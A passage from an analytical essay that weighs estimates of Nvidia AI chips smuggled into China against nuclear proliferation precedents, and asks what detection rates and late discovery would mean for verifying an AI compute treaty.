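These are only the programmes that became public. Baker acknowledges that nobody would know about a programme kept perfectly secret, but thinks there are probably few of them, because a state with a bomb usually wants others to know and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors did.

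### Warnings that led to nothing

Some of these delays happened because people did not act on their suspicions. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, said thirty years later that the authorities had been ready to arrest Khan in 1975 but the CIA had asked them to keep watching him instead. The United States restored aid to Pakistan in 1981, when it wanted help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

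In August 1987 an Iraqi delegation asked two German companies, Degussa and Leybold, for a foundry, supposedly to work with tungsten but actually to make the uranium parts of a bomb. Khidir Hamza, who led the delegation, told Albright that the companies' representatives said openly that they knew the equipment was not for peaceful purposes. They still offered to supply it for about $120 million, but Iraq eventually declined. Hamza's account deserves some caution, since experts have disputed other things he said about the programme.

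In 1989, an official at the German firm Interatom noticed that Iraqi trainees were asking sensitive questions about enrichment equipment. The official raised this with one of the Iraqi leaders, who told the trainees to be more careful.

Albright found that Western governments closed particular loopholes only after a major scandal, and that companies often did not stay vigilant. Something similar may have happened with chips. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, insiders accuse Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and his deputies of impeding investigations. One source said cases "died inside Commerce", and the department's investigators turned to the FBI. These accusations come from one side, and Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

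The response to a warning can also be inadequate. Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had stopped selling to the company in 2025, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At the average price of Megaspeed's earlier imports, that would be about 23,000 chips.

### Estimating how many chips smugglers have moved

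Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate starts from public allegations in indictments and press investigations. These cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, which is about a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have imported legally or made itself by the end of 2025. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the total. If Megaspeed still has all its chips, as Nvidia's later statements suggest, the total falls to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

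Epoch AI then estimates the real amount smuggled in two ways. The first follows chips as they leave the legal supply chain. It reduces the alleged amounts to allow for false claims and shipments that never arrived, then scales the result up to include undetected smuggling. This gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second estimate is based on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise them. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops the following month. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. With middle values of 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, the total would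 be 120,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, which would raise the total to about 146,000. Its full simulation for 2024 and 2025 gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the first. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is closer to the estimate with less weight because both estimates have a long tail of very high values, which pulls up the average. For example, if each estimate were equally likely to be 1, 2 or 6, each would have a median of 2, but the average of one draw from each would have a median of 3.5.

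Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. The estimates share five cases and depend heavily on the same few newspapers, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider.

### The assumed detection rate

The biggest unknown is the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has become public. Epoch AI's main text gives a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent, with a median of 24.5 per cent. Dividing the 282,000 H100-equivalents by the detection rate gives the simplest estimate of total smuggling.

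| Detection rate | Total without discounts | Total with approximate discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 | 612,000 |
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |

At a 25 per cent detection rate, the simple method gives more than twice Epoch AI's median of 530,000 diverted chips, because Epoch AI discounts the reported cases. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers went to China, as did between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Using the midpoints reduces the total from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes that reporting is about 80 per cent accurate, which leaves 153,000. The right-hand column divides that by the detection rate. At 25 per cent, the result is still a little above Epoch AI's median, probably because the simulation also discounts the smaller cases.

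The discounted totals at detection rates of 80 and 10 per cent are close to the ends of Epoch AI's interval for diverted chips. Nearly all of the interval's width could therefore come from the detection rate, the input with the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI based the rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (about 33 per cent). The discrepancy between the text and the footnote affects only the low end of the estimate, where a detection rate of 60 per cent gives a total about a third higher than a rate of 80 per cent.

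### Other estimates

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 10 per cent of the training capacity that China acquired that year.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added a simulation for 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. The Super Micro indictment alone raised its median for the whole country in 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI puts the 2025 figure higher, at 480,000, because it estimates that smugglers moved more chips that year and that a larger share of them, about half, were Blackwells.

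The three estimates are fairly close but not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's model of the Chinese market follows the one CNAS used.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. At the price per unit of computing power in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because countries often record the same trade differently, especially when goods only pass through a port. But it is large, and it covers only one possible smuggling route.

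A much larger allegation appeared in November 2026, when two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, said she had helped arrange shipments that moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, according to a press report cited by Grunewald. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* adds that most were H100s and H200s. If so, this one network would have moved nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's whole list from April. However, EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) notes that a Korean broadcaster's version did not establish how much had physically reached China. It is also unclear how many of these chips were Megaspeed's.

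If most of the allegation is true, concerns shipments before 2026 and does not overlap with the earlier cases, the 80 per cent detection rate must be wrong, because at that rate only about 70,000 H100-equivalents would have been left to discover after April, even before any discounts. The new case would then make a lower detection rate and a larger total more likely.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports the latest figure, which is also high. Data from the research firm SemiAnalysis show that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be around 950,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Amazon's New Carlisle data centre. This is within Epoch AI's interval and may include chips that arrived in 2026, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Epoch's estimate.

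### Discovering smuggling and stopping it

Epoch AI's detection rate counts all smuggling that eventually comes to light, even if the chips reached China long before anyone found out. Epoch AI argues that the rate should be higher than for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but the rate is weak evidence of how often officials stop chips on the way.

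That share appears to be much smaller. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million at Kuala Lumpur airport (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Officials stopped another shipment in October (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). The paperwork in both cases described the servers as ordinary components. Together, the two seizures were worth less than 1 per cent of the $3.2 billion gap in the trade figures, though they came after the period those figures cover and there may have been others.

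C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. In one, universities and research institutions acquire the chips directly.

Other evidence appears only once the chips are in use. In November 2026, researchers found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in finished Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such traces can't show whether the developers used smuggled chips or rented them abroad. Chinese financing documents have been more specific. Grunewald describes filings in which Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, rents banned servers in China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot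 disputes the filings.

### What a late discovery is worth

Late warnings have been more useful for centrifuges than they would be for chips, because a centrifuge programme takes so long. Albright and colleagues estimate that going from scratch to a working plant takes about ten years. A government that notices the purchases in the fourth year still has several years for diplomacy, sanctions or sabotage. The programme also has to keep buying materials and spare parts, which gives suppliers more chances to notice it.

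A chip can be in use a few weeks after delivery. In the Super Micro case, the servers that brokers allegedly diverted in a few weeks of April and May 2025 held about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. If the buyers had needed six weeks to install them, they could have finished such a run in early October. Prosecutors announced the first charges more than five months later, in March 2026. Super Micro's co-founder was arrested on 19 March, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

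The authorities apparently had suspicions earlier. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment. Investigators often keep quiet while they gather evidence, which makes sense for a prosecution but would be a serious problem if the aim were to stop a training run.

A simple calculation shows how much the difference in time matters. If a hidden programme has a chance *h* of being discovered each month, the chance that someone discovers it within *n* months is

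1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

If watchers had a 2 per cent chance of discovering a programme each month, they would discover 91 per cent of programmes that last ten years but only 10 per cent of those that last five months. To catch 90 per cent of the five-month programmes, they would need a monthly chance of about 37 per cent. In practice the chance would vary, but equally good intelligence would still catch far fewer chip programmes in time.

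Late detection is also harder to remedy for AI chips than for centrifuges. If inspectors find an enrichment plant after it has made one bomb's worth of uranium, they can at least prevent it from making a second. The uranium may be hard to find, but the state can't copy it. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy to another country in hours, and seizing the chips that trained it does not remove the copies.

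Finding the hardware after a training run would still limit further harm, because the same 29,000 chips could do three more runs of that size in the following year, and a state needs many chips to put a model to wide use. The prospect of exposure a year later might also deter a government considering a violation, especially if it expected severe penalties. But if an agreement's purpose is to keep a particular model from existing, discovery after training means that the agreement has failed.

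### How far smuggling resembles breaking a treaty

The best available evidence about how AI chips disappear from lawful trade comes from cases of smuggling past export controls. These cases show that front companies can buy tens of thousands of chips, and that sellers, governments and reporters often notice only after delivery. They are only partly relevant to a treaty, because they don't show how often its inspectors would catch a violation.

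China has not agreed to American export controls, so it has no duty to enforce them. Chinese dealers advertise, reporters can call them, and Chinese customs officers record AI servers as imports. Some owners have also been open about their servers. i24NEWS's *Firms tied to Alice Huang listed $270 million in AI servers* (2026) reports that the firms listed these servers in China while the United States was investigating chip diversion. If China had signed a treaty and wanted to break it, most of this evidence would probably disappear. China could omit the servers from its trade figures, and Epoch AI's second estimate would have almost no data.

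A US Commerce Department official can't enter a data centre in Shenzhen and ask for its purchase records, but a treaty could require China to let inspectors do so. It could also require a chip register. American investigators now work without either, so the detection rate might be considerably higher under a well-run treaty.

American law and a treaty would also forbid different things. Smuggling a chip into China would break American law, but the chip might comply fully with a treaty if China declared it to inspectors. A laboratory could also carry out a training run forbidden by the treaty on chips that it had bought legally or that Huawei had made, and even catching every smuggler would not reveal it. Violations by the United States would not show up in this evidence, because American companies don't need to smuggle Nvidia chips.

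A treaty violator might also buy on a smaller scale. Smugglers supply a large commercial market and keep buying as long as it is profitable, which gives investigators many chances to catch them. A government wanting one run of 10^26 FLOP would need less than 5 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate, and could then stop buying. Only two cases on Epoch AI's list are clearly larger than this, and they make up most of the total. The detection rate may therefore be lower for a single medium-sized purchase than for smuggling as a whole.

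Baker's reason for thinking that few nuclear programmes remain secret also applies less well to AI. A state with a bomb usually wants its enemies to know, because a bomb they don't know about can't deter them. A state that had secretly trained a forbidden model for research or hacking could keep it secret for years while using it, and would have good reason to.
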